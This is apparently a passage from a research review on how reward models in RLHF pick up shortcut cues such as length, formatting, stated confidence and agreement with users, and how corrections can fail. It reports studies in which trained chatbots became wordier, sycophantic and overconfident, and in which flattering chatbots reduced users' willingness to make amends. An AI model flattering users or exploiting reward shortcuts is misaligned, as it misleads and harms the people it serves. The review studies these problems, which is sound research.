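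Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each answer. Seven were rough text measures of qualities in the survey. For example, they measured informativeness by how often numbers and capitalised words appeared. The other five, including length, formatting and refusal language, were not in the survey. They compared answers to the same prompt, which kept differences between people and questions from affecting the results.

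Length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received about 5.6 more points, with the other features held equal. Relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points, lists and headings added 1.9, and refusal language subtracted 2.1. The model and the position of its answer explained 19.5 percent of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven text measures of what people said they valued raised this to 22.6 percent. Adding the five features nobody had asked about instead raised it to 23.1 percent, so those features were at least as closely tied to ratings as the seven measures were.

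This is weak evidence that people reward padding. PRISM instructed the models to stay under 50 words, and the median answer in the analysis had 57. An extra sentence in an answer that short often adds something useful, while an extra page in a long answer may not. People also thought the longer answers were more factual and informative.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who said a quality was important gave it more weight. With the text measures, the weight rose by an average of only 0.09 points for each standard deviation of stated importance, which could easily be chance. They also tried a measure based on other participants' impressions of each model. If others found a model factual, people who valued factuality tended to rate its answers higher. With this measure, the average increase was 0.93 points, about four times its standard error.

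There are several possible explanations for the weak link between stated priorities and ratings:

- **Poor self-knowledge.** People may not know what influences their ratings. But in that case the link should stay weak whichever way researchers measure the qualities, and it became stronger when they used other people's impressions.
- **Poor measures.** Counting capitalised words is a crude test of informativeness, and it hardly matched what participants perceived as factual. This probably explains much of the gap. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the impressions were averages over many people and covered only answers that someone had chosen.
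- **Context.** Length counted for more when the prompt was longer or the topic was controversial. Someone who says they like short answers may be right about quick questions and still want a full account of a political dispute.

These explanations have different consequences for a reward model that favours length. If people misunderstand their own judgements, length may be swaying them in ways they would reject. If the measures are poor, what people say and what they reward may not conflict. If context explains the conflict, the model's error would be rewarding length equally on every prompt.

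Participants' more specific statements predicted their choices better. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their other conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The pattern held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations. If the trend is extended in a straight line, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length roughly no weight. However, the automatic search detected such requests from only 7 percent of participants and missed most of the requests that an independent reader found. How important people considered one surveyed quality relative to another did not predict how they treated length.

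### One person's taste for length

Some people may therefore have a real preference for longer answers that others lack. After adjusting for how much each person's ratings varied, Chen and colleagues estimated an average weight on length of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, about two thirds of people fall between 0.06 and 0.40, and about 9 percent give length a negative weight. A reward model that learned the average exactly would still favour long answers too much for some users and too little for others.

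It is much harder to tell which users have which preferences. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 across the 12 features. In their simulations, real differences of the estimated size produced a correlation of only about 0.04 for length. Starting from that figure, the standard formula relating a test's length to its reliability implies that each person would need roughly 65 conversations before stable differences accounted for half of the variation in people's estimated weights.

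The main analysis found strong evidence that raters differ in their lasting taste for length, but a statistical method with fewer assumptions could not rule out that they all have the same taste.

Personal information did little to improve predictions of raters' choices. A model that treated everyone alike ranked 65.8 percent of pairs correctly. Adding the best sources of personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

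*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation on people rather than on stored ratings. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 participants returned for blind conversations with four models. They preferred models trained on the PRISM ratings to both a generic model and one given a description of the user. Tailoring the training to each person added little beyond training on everyone's pooled ratings.

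Ratings collected two years earlier still improved the models for the same people, which suggests that the ratings were not mostly noise. But the trained models were also wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, traits that participants rewarded in short conversations. Kirk and colleagues warn that these traits could harm people in the long run. Participants viewed systems that ask for their preferences more favourably than systems that infer them. Asking people how long they want responses to be would also avoid the need for dozens of conversations to infer it.

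### Stable errors and reasonable changes of mind

A rater's choices can be consistent and still be mistaken. A reader who believes that wine helps people sleep may repeatedly choose the confident answer recommending it, regardless of the answers' order or wording. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports on two small language models that scored 300 answers three times each. One gave identical scores all three times for 97.3 percent of answers, and the other for 92.3 percent. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with one another. The more consistent model also scored answers an average of 23 points higher than the human raters did.

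Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is not enough, because one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater would be consistent when retested, but pooling their ratings would mix judgments of two different qualities.

A rater can also fail a test for good reasons. She might form a reasonable preference for a list on the spot, then choose the paragraph later because she has more time to read. The person who rated the neutral answer about Kanye West 87 and then 54 may have seen it first as balanced and then as evasive, and both are reasonable descriptions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses an answer in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object more strongly when choices vary with something a model should not learn, such as the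 order of the answers.

The same limits apply when researchers test a reward model by rewording an answer. A change in the score shows that the cue affects it, but the change is an error only if the two versions are equally good. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent for the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied. A model can also pass the test and still be wrong. It could give a list and a paragraph the same score when a tired reader needs the list, or give the false advice about wine the same high score in every paraphrase.

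## Task outcomes as the standard

Under the outcome standard, the quality of an answer depends on how people do when they use it. A reader who follows the advice about wine will probably sleep worse, even if she consistently chose it. Researchers let people use the answers, measure their results, and check whether the cues that attract people's choices also improve those results. A cue that predicts choices but not results is a bias, and a reward model that has learned to favour it has learned a shortcut.

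The check takes two regressions over pairs of answers to the same question:

difference in choices = b × difference in cue + error

difference in results = v × difference in cue + error

These regressions resemble the lens model's equations, with a measured result in place of quality. If longer answers win more votes but people sleep no better after following them, b is positive and v is zero, so length is a bias. If v is positive too, the preference for length is at least partly justified. It may still be too strong, but the regressions alone can't show this, because votes and minutes of sleep have different units and someone has to decide how many votes an extra minute is worth.

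Researchers also need to assign answers to readers at random. If readers picked their own, the worst sleepers might pick the longest answers, and length would seem to harm sleep.

### Letting people use the answers

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on step-by-step plans for answering questions. They took 150 school maths problems and 150 trivia questions that GPT-4o had got wrong without a plan. For each question, language models wrote two plans that differed in detail, number of steps or strategy. None of the plans gave away the answer.

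The 126 users came from university courses and online forums. For each question, most of them first saw both plans and picked the one they expected to help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called it a tie. The website then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice, and showed it one step at a time, with a calculator for maths and a web search for trivia. Users had three minutes, and the researchers recorded whether the first answer was right and how long it took. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 uses of a plan.

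Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would already know the answer the second time. A plan could therefore look good just because stronger users happened to get it. To allow for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each user a skill, θ, and each combination of question and plan a difficulty, β:

P(first answer is right) = σ(γ(θ − β))

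Here γ measures how sharply the combination separates strong users from weak ones. Otherwise the formula works like the Bradley-Terry one, with skill and difficulty in place of the two answers' scores. A second equation covers the time taken, for correct answers only:

expected log of time = μ + γ(β − θ)

The researchers left out the time taken on wrong answers because a slow failure could mean either confusion or persistence. They fitted a single difficulty score for each plan, rescaled separately in the equations for accuracy and time. For each question, the plan with the lower score counts as the more helpful of the two.

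The table shows how often each method of choosing between the two plans picked the more helpful one. A coin toss would pick it 50 percent of the time. For the last row, a GPT-4o agent followed both plans, and its own accuracy and speed determined the choice.

| Basis for the choice | Maths (%) | Trivia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o's preference | 58.7 | 56.3 |
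| Preferences of six reward models | 51.3 to 60.0 | 50.7 to 53.3 |
| GPT-4o's own results with the plans | 57.3 | 62.7 |

With 150 questions in each subject, the standard error is about 4 points, so most of these figures are hard to distinguish from chance. The reward models were better at predicting which plan users preferred, matching the majority's choice on 53 to 67 percent of questions. They had apparently learned something about users' preferences but very little about which plans help users.

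The website ignored users' choices when it assigned plans, so users sometimes got the plan they had picked and sometimes the one they had rejected. Their accuracy and speed were about the same either way. This suggests that users did not know which plan suited them personally, which a majority vote alone could not show.

One of the maths problems shows how a plan can look better but help people less. A basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, making four free throws and five two-point shots per game. Users had to find how many three-point shots she averages per game. One plan starts with the totals. Free throws account for 60 points and two-point shots for 150, leaving 135 points. That is 45 three-point shots, or 3 per game. The other plan starts by dividing 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game. Subtracting 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-point shots leaves 9 points, or 3 three-point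 shots.

Most users preferred the first plan, perhaps because people often learn to add things up before they divide. Only 30 percent of those who followed it answered correctly on the first try, while everyone who followed the second plan did. Both methods are valid, but the first involves larger numbers and probably makes mistakes more likely.

This kind of failure was common. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by users and the agent to follow the least helpful plans, and most involved a correct step carried out badly. An expert who checked only whether the steps were right would have passed those plans. In another maths pair, though, one plan led to the wrong answer, and every user preferred its neat series of calculations to a correct plan that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round.

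### How much the noise could hide

People used each plan only about eight times, so some of the labels for which plan was more helpful must be wrong. Suppose 85 percent of people would succeed with one plan and 75 percent with the other. After eight uses of each, the better plan would have more successes only about 69 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

Wrong labels pull the measured accuracy of every method of choosing towards 50 percent, just as randomly reversed labels weaken a preference for lists. If 31 percent of the labels are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the users' errors, users who picked the better plan 75 percent of the time would appear to do so only about 60 percent of the time. Across both subjects, users' choices actually agreed with the labels 53.8 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 48 to 60. On these assumptions, the best estimate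 of users' true success rate is 60 percent, and it could be as high as 75. The real labels may be more accurate than assumed here because they also use time and adjust for skill, but they would be less accurate for plans that differ by less than 10 points.

Several of the checks that Balepur and colleagues report don't settle whether one plan in each pair was really better. Five runs of the fitting procedure agreed on every label, but all five used the same data. Judging the plans by accuracy alone, by time alone or by simple averages gave similar results, but again from the same data. The plans labeled better clearly outperformed the others, but the researchers had chosen the labels from those results, so a gap would appear even if the two plans in each pair were equally good. The researchers also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of each user's history and tested it on the rest.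 It predicted accuracy, though not time, almost as well on the new attempts as on those it was fitted to. Much of that success could come from its estimates of each user's skill.

The comparison between users' preferred and rejected plans is much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the labels. If two plans typically differ by 10 points in accuracy and users pick the better one 75 percent of the time, users should be 5 points more accurate with the plan they picked than with the one they rejected. About two thirds of users compared plans first, so there were perhaps 700 uses each of preferred and rejected plans in each subject. The standard error of the difference would then be about 2 points, so a 5-point gap would probably have been visible.

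The labels can't be pure noise either, because GPT-4o's results with the trivia plans predicted them 62.7 percent of the time, about three standard errors above chance. Noise has probably lowered all the figures in the table, but it is unlikely that it masks a strong ability to recognise helpful plans. A firmer test would be to split the users randomly into two halves and check how often their labels agree.

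### Brevity in maths and in trivia

To find out which cues attracted people, Balepur and colleagues measured five surface features of each plan: number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, variety of vocabulary and readability. They used the differences in these features between the two plans to predict choices and results. The table shows the percentage of variance that the five features explained together. The figures include a penalty for the number of features, so they can fall below zero when the features explain nothing.

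| What the features predicted | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences | 12.3 | 13.7 |
| Preferences of GPT-4o and the reward models | 37.1 | 57.8 |
| Helpfulness to users | −1.7 | 5.2 |

Surface features therefore influenced the models' preferences far more than the users', and explained almost none of the variation in helpfulness. Noise may again account for part of that last result, since features can't explain random variation. The weights on individual features are a better guide, because noise makes them less precise but doesn't shrink them on average.

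Users preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step in both subjects. In trivia, plans with fewer steps and plans with shorter steps were both more helpful (p = 0.02 for each). Brevity was therefore partly a valid cue there, and a reward model that learned to ignore it would have lost useful information. GPT-4o and the reward models instead favoured trivia plans with more steps. The GPT-4o agent also did better with fewer steps, which may help explain why the reward models picked the plan that helped the agent only 35 to 43 percent of the time.

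The number of steps had almost no measured effect on helpfulness in maths (a weight of −0.01, compared with −0.20 in trivia). By the outcome standard, the users' preference for fewer steps therefore looks reasonable in trivia but like a bias in maths. However, the p-value of 0.92 for the maths weight implies a standard error of very roughly 0.1, so brevity could have helped nearly as much in maths as in trivia without the regression detecting it. Showing that a feature predicts choices but not results requires showing that an effect is absent, which takes far more data than 150 noisy pairs.

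### When one result improves and another doesn't

In the plan experiment, accuracy and speed were natural measures of success. In other settings, researchers can reasonably choose among several measures, and whether a cue looks useful may depend on which one they choose.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied whether explanations help people recognise when a model is right. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. In the main experiment on length, 179 people each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. The researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third kind had no reasoning, only a sentence such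 as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

Longer explanations distorted people's judgments of reliability by making them trust the same answers more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, people rated the correct answer as more likely to be right 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent of the time with no reasoning, where guessing would give 50 percent. The statistical test moderately favoured there being no difference between the two.

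The participants didn't choose between explanations, so the experiment doesn't directly measure a preference for length. Still, raters who find a long answer more believable will probably choose it more often. The experiment also didn't test whether people learned anything from the longer explanations, and learning might be why someone asks for one.

Expressions of confidence were more useful. Steyvers and colleagues selected cases in which the model's wording happened to match the probability it internally assigned to its answer, so that it sounded sure only when this probability was high. In these cases people were better at recognising which answers were correct. But in the multiple-choice experiments, where participants also answered the questions themselves, their answers were no more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. Across these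 experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

A well-placed hedge therefore helped people know when to trust the answer, but did not change how often they got the question right. Knowing when to trust an answer would matter more to someone who could look up the doubtful ones or ask a specialist. A researcher who measured only final answers in this experiment might conclude that honest hedging is a matter of style.

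Programmers' success can also be measured in several ways. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 programmers, mostly students, solve as many short coding tasks as they could in 35 minutes. Some worked without AI, and the others had a chat assistant or automatic code suggestions from one of seven models. The researchers compared the time per task with how often programmers accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat, and with their ratings of the assistant's helpfulness.

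| Model | Change in time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 5.1 |

Programmers without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. CodeLlama 34B apparently saved them about as much time as GPT-3.5 did, yet they liked it less than the smaller CodeLlama model, which saved no time. They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat responses were slow. But they were more likely to keep the suggestions they accepted from CodeLlama 34B than those they accepted from the smaller model, a difference that a count of acceptances would not show.

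Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't track their performance. That is a lot to infer from a mismatch in one model. GPT-3.5 was well liked and also saved time. Only about 25 to 35 people used each version of a model, and the time saved with CodeLlama 34B could have been chance (p = 0.12), as could the difference in acceptance rates between the two CodeLlama models (p = 0.19). The mismatch also depends on measuring performance by time per task. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed, so that measure shows no clear benefit to compare with their preferences.

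Some of the programmers' dislike may have been justified even if CodeLlama 34B saved them time. Irrelevant suggestions interrupt people's thoughts, and waiting ten seconds for a reply is annoying. The time it takes to finish a task doesn't necessarily reflect either problem.

### After a flattering answer

When people ask for personal advice, the outcome that matters may be what they do next. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a response that either took that person's side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. According to the paper's 2025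 preprint, the chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

After the real conversations, people whose chatbot had sided with them felt about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. But they rated the chatbot's responses 9 percent higher for quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgement and willingness to make amends were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants also wrote to the other person. Of the participants who had read the flattering response, 50 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest.

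If making amends is the right outcome, flattery is clearly a cue that wins approval and makes results worse. The imagined disputes support this reading because a community had judged the person to be at fault, but the outcome standard then depends on that community's judgement. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and being less willing to apologise could be an improvement for them.

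It is also unclear how much of the difference flattery caused. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral responses as approval. Most of the difference may have come from the disapproving chatbot making people more willing to apologise.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. These measures differ from willingness to apologise, but the results suggest that disapproval could account for part of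 the earlier effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues' main experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with access to a chatbot, which was flattering, neutral or challenging, discussed a personal topic with it every other day. After each conversation, users of the flattering chatbot felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one. Over the three weeks, however, they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale, though they didn't spend less time with other people. The researchers planned the satisfaction measure in advance but classed it as exploratory, so the small difference needs to be replicated.

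A researcher would conclude from the first conversation that flattery helped, but might conclude after three weeks that it did harm. OpenAI faced the same problem with its GPT-4o update, which users liked in a short trial. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three chatbots, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice. People who wanted to feel understood still benefited, even if their social lives later suffered.

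### What counts as a result

Many requests have no result that anyone could reasonably measure. When someone asks for a poem, an explanation of a historical event or help with a letter of condolence, there may be nothing to score except whether they liked the response. The researcher then has to rely on people's own choices again.

Even where a result exists, measuring it can be expensive. The plan experiment cost $4,000 for 300 questions that people could answer in minutes. Measuring an answer's effect on sleep would be much harder. Suppose one answer gives people ten more minutes of sleep than another, and that sleep varies between people with a standard deviation of an hour. By a standard rule of thumb, a study would need about 576 people for each answer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Developers train reward models on tens of thousands of pairs of answers, so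 they could test only a small sample this way.

Someone also has to choose which result to measure and when. Balepur and colleagues counted a plan as better if it led to correct answers quickly, which suits a person who just wants the answer, but a student may learn more from a slower plan. If 90 percent of students reach the answer today with plan A and 80 percent with plan B, but next week only 60 percent of the plan A group can solve a similar problem alone, compared with 75 percent of the plan B group, then which plan is better depends on when the students are tested. Mozannar and colleagues note that their measures don't show whether programmers lose skills by relying on AI. The data can't determine which of these results should count, and people using the same assistant may want different ones.

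The choice of measure matters most for cues that make an answer pleasant. Suppose two answers about sleep contain the same advice, and readers prefer the warmer one but sleep equally well after either. A study that measures only sleep would count warmth as a bias, because it predicts which answer readers choose but not how well they sleep. But enjoyment is also a result. If readers enjoyed the warmer answer more, they were better off with it, and warmth was a constitutive cue whose benefit the study didn't measure. A cue that has no effect on a measured result is therefore a shortcut only if the measure covers everything the reader had reason to want from the answer.

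Balepur and colleagues want developers to train models on how well people do when they use the answers, but warn that doing only this could be paternalistic, like telling people to "eat your veggies". They suggest that developers can still adapt the answers to each user's preferences.

Users did about as well with the plans they had picked as with the ones they had rejected, so giving them their preferred plans would hardly have reduced their accuracy or speed. Training a language model to produce plans that users prefer is riskier, because the model would not be limited to two workable plans. If users prefer plans with fewer steps, training can shorten the plans until they leave out a necessary step.

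## What happens when a cue is removed from the reward

A developer who decides that length is a shortcut will usually change the reward so that longer answers stop earning higher scores. The language model then trains on the changed reward, so if the developer was wrong about length, the mistake can affect every answer the model later writes. Even if the developer was right, the change can also affect other features that tend to come with length, such as hedges, examples and warnings.

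### Penalties, subtraction and ties

The simplest method is a fixed penalty. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tests a common version that subtracts 0.001 points per character, so a 2,000-character answer loses 2 points. Reward models score on different scales, so the same penalty can be too large for one model and too small for another. In the paper's tests, the penalty did not change one reward model's rankings.

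A second method estimates from data how much to subtract. In its basic form,

corrected score = r(x, y) − g × length(y)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and g is the weight that a regression finds for length in the reward model's scores. A fixed penalty has the same form, with a number the developer picks in place of g. Huang and colleagues don't assume a straight line. They subtract the average score of answers of about the same length, which they estimate with a regression that gives nearby lengths the most weight. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small extra model to learn the curve. A curve can follow the scores more closely than a line can, but it is no better at showing how much of the pattern is an error.

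The third method trains the reward on ties. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, take the preferred answer from a pair, rewrite it so that (as nearly as possible) only the cue changes, and label each version the winner half the time. If the scores of the two versions differ by m, the average penalty is

−½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The penalty is lowest when the gap, m, is zero. A gap of 0.64 in favour of a list gives a penalty of 0.744, and no gap gives 0.693, so training narrows the gap. Pairs that the model already scores equally have no effect. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest gaps, and reduce the model's reliance on the cue by a similar amount with fewer ties than random selection needs. But a model that has correctly learned to favour lists for recipes may have some of its largest gaps on recipe pairs, and this selection would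 then train against a real preference first.

Each method is right only under an assumption about what the cue is worth:

| Method | What it does to length | When this is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Takes off a chosen amount per character | The model overrates each extra character by that amount, on every request |
| Subtraction | Takes off the average score for that length | Longer and shorter answers are equally good on average |
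| Ties | Trains both versions towards the same score | The two versions are equally good for the reader |

Huang and colleagues assume that, for answers A and B of any two lengths, the expected value of R(A) − R(B) is zero. Moya and colleagues assume that preferences depend only on "core" features and that the cue is not one of them. Both methods assume from the start that the cue is a shortcut, so neither can test whether it is.

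### What a wrong assumption costs

Suppose a reward model scores the content of every answer perfectly and gives no weight to length itself. As in the earlier example, length has no value in itself but has a correlation of 0.5 with content. Answers one standard deviation longer than average then score 0.5 higher on average, and subtracting the average score for each length removes that 0.5. The corrected score is C − 0.5L, where C is content and L is length.

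Before the correction, the model picked the better of two random answers every time. Afterwards, assuming normal distributions, it picks the better one 83 percent of the time, and it penalises a writer who adds length without changing the content. The correction removed evidence of quality that the model was using properly. A regression that also included content would have given length a weight of zero and subtracted nothing, but nobody has a perfect measure of content.

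Real reward models often overrate length, and then a rough correction can help. Across 33 reward models, subtracting the estimated effect of length raised scores on RewardBench by 3.11 points on average, compared with 2.18 for the fixed penalty, and no model lost more than about one point. Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to train language models. In one of four set-ups, a small Llama model wrote answers averaging 2,404 characters after training on the original scores and 1,867 after training on the corrected ones. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 51 percent with the correction and 42 percent without it. That measure removes the effect of length, so it would not show a loss if readers had wanted the longer answers. But the model's average on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning was also 1.5 points higher with the correction.

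For cases where their assumption fails, Huang and colleagues add a constant that sets how much of the estimated effect to subtract. Choosing this constant requires a reference standard. In the earlier example where half of the raters' extra taste for length was an error, that error accounted for only 0.10 of the learned weight of 0.49. The right correction would remove about a fifth of the weight, but that fraction can't be inferred from the reward model's scores.

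According to Fein and colleagues, Bu and colleagues observed in 2025 that existing methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and lead to poor downstream results. Training against structure, which both people and reward models had favoured, likewise moved Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models away from people's choices.

The same correction can also help one reward model and harm another. Fein and colleagues tried removing a preference for confidence. They attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a model would favour high confidence on questions it could answer and low confidence on the others. They used a correlation to measure how closely each model followed this pattern, then removed the part of the model's internal representation associated with stated confidence, at half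 and full strength.

| Reward model | No removal | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Removing the cue completely doubled the correlation for the first model and cut it by more than half for the other two. The two Skywork models share a training method and differ mainly in the language model they started from. The preference for confidence was mostly a shortcut in one of them, but in the other it apparently carried information about which answers were right.

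Agreement with the user was harder still to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer and added the user's own suggestion. The models favoured agreeing in 24 to 63 percent of cases when the suggestion was wrong, and in 60 to nearly 100 percent when it was right. The researchers could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss. Answers should agree with a user who is right, so a correction that penalises all agreement will also penalise some good answers.

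### A narrower target for length

Fein and colleagues require only that a reward model not prefer a wrong answer to a right one just because the wrong one is more verbose. They don't require neutrality about length everywhere, so they avoid much of the argument over what length is worth. In their test with school mathematics questions, a model should therefore prefer a correct solution to a wrong one equally often whether the correct one is long or short.

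The older model that favoured long solutions and the newer ones that penalised length both missed this target. Anyone who only wanted to stop reward models from favouring long answers would still consider the newer models a success.

To correct them, Fein and colleagues average the model's internal representations of long correct solutions, subtract the average for short correct ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction, p, that roughly stands for verbosity. They then remove it from the representation h of each new answer:

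corrected h = h − (p · h) p

This narrowed the gap in both kinds of model. On a broader test set, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older model. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had been marking down correct answers for being long, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31. That rise was an improvement because the model needed to give length more credit, but a developer aiming for zero correlation would have counted it as a failure.

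The correction had little effect on general accuracy, with the average on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss because it is within five points. That margin is generous, since five points separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

Almost any of the reference standards would support this target, because hardly anyone wants a wrong answer to outrank a correct one because of its length. Checking it requires only an answer key. The target is less useful for sleep advice, where a response may be partly right, and it doesn't settle how a reward model should rank two correct answers of different lengths. Someone learning mathematics might have good reason to prefer the longer solution.

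### A penalty that made a model overconfident

Even when a penalty makes answers shorter as intended, it can change them in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models in the confidence experiment. They trained the language model on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward was

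r(x, y) − λ × tokens / 100

where a token is a word or part of a word. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8, so that an extra 100 tokens cost nothing, 4 points or 8 points, and repeated the training four times at each level.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
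| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change, and a measure of sycophancy did not change significantly. A developer who checked only length and MMLU accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. The rise in confidence fits the earlier explanation that a length penalty discourages hedges. The penalty could have lowered accuracy more directly, because a model that writes less has less room to work out an answer. The developer would have shorter answers that sounded more confident but were wrong more often. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

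Penalising length could also increase sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. This may be because criticism usually needs an explanation. Sycophancy did not increase in the training experiment, but a developer who penalises length would still have reason to check for it.

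### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by their effect on the language model trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward of its answers rises or falls, and whether any other spurious cue changes.

| Change in true reward | No other spurious cue shifts | Another spurious cue shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
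| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty falls in the bottom right cell if the true reward is factual accuracy on open questions. Someone who cared only about brevity and multiple-choice accuracy would put it in a different cell. The classification also depends on which cues the researcher has listed as spurious, and a shift in either direction counts. A length penalty that happened to make a model less overconfident would therefore count as contaminated success, although most people would welcome the change.

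Developers usually judge a corrected reward model by its scores on a fixed set of test answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers cannot always use these scores to distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if they know the exact true reward of every test answer.

A small example adapted from their proof shows why. Suppose that only accuracy matters, but the reward model's score is length plus confidence plus accuracy, each with a standard deviation of 1. The developers remove length, leaving confidence plus accuracy. In the test answers, which other models wrote, the three features are unrelated. The correction looks good on these answers. The reward model now picks the more accurate of two random answers 75 percent of the time, up from 70 percent, and its weights on confidence and accuracy don't change.

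Suppose three developers each use this corrected reward to train a different language model. Before the correction, training pushed each model towards longer answers and towards other features that correlated with length in that model's own writing. Without that push, length falls by one standard deviation in all three models. At an optimisation strength of 1, each correlated feature changes by its correlation with length, with the sign reversed.

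| Longer answers in the model's own writing | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate (−0.5) | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| Less confident (−0.5), more accurate (+0.25) | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| More accurate (+0.5) | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All three developers saw the same test results because they used the same reward model, correction and test answers. But the models they were about to train differed in how length related to confidence and accuracy in their writing. The test answers came from other models, so they didn't contain that information. Adding more answers from the same source or measuring accuracy better would not supply it.

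The theorem shows that identical test results can precede different outcomes. It doesn't show how often this happens, and a good test score may still make success more likely. The theorem also assumes that the test answers differ from those of the model being trained. If developers test on that model's own answers and know how strong the optimisation will be, they can estimate the result in advance by giving more weight to the answers that training will favour. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the original model rarely writes.

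A test based on rankings also misses changes in scale. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but doubles the effective strength of the optimisation. In the first example, that would raise the share of lists from 65.5 to 78 percent. Removing a cue usually changes how widely the scores spread, so it can strengthen or weaken the optimisation even when the order of the answers stays the same.

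### Checking the newly trained model

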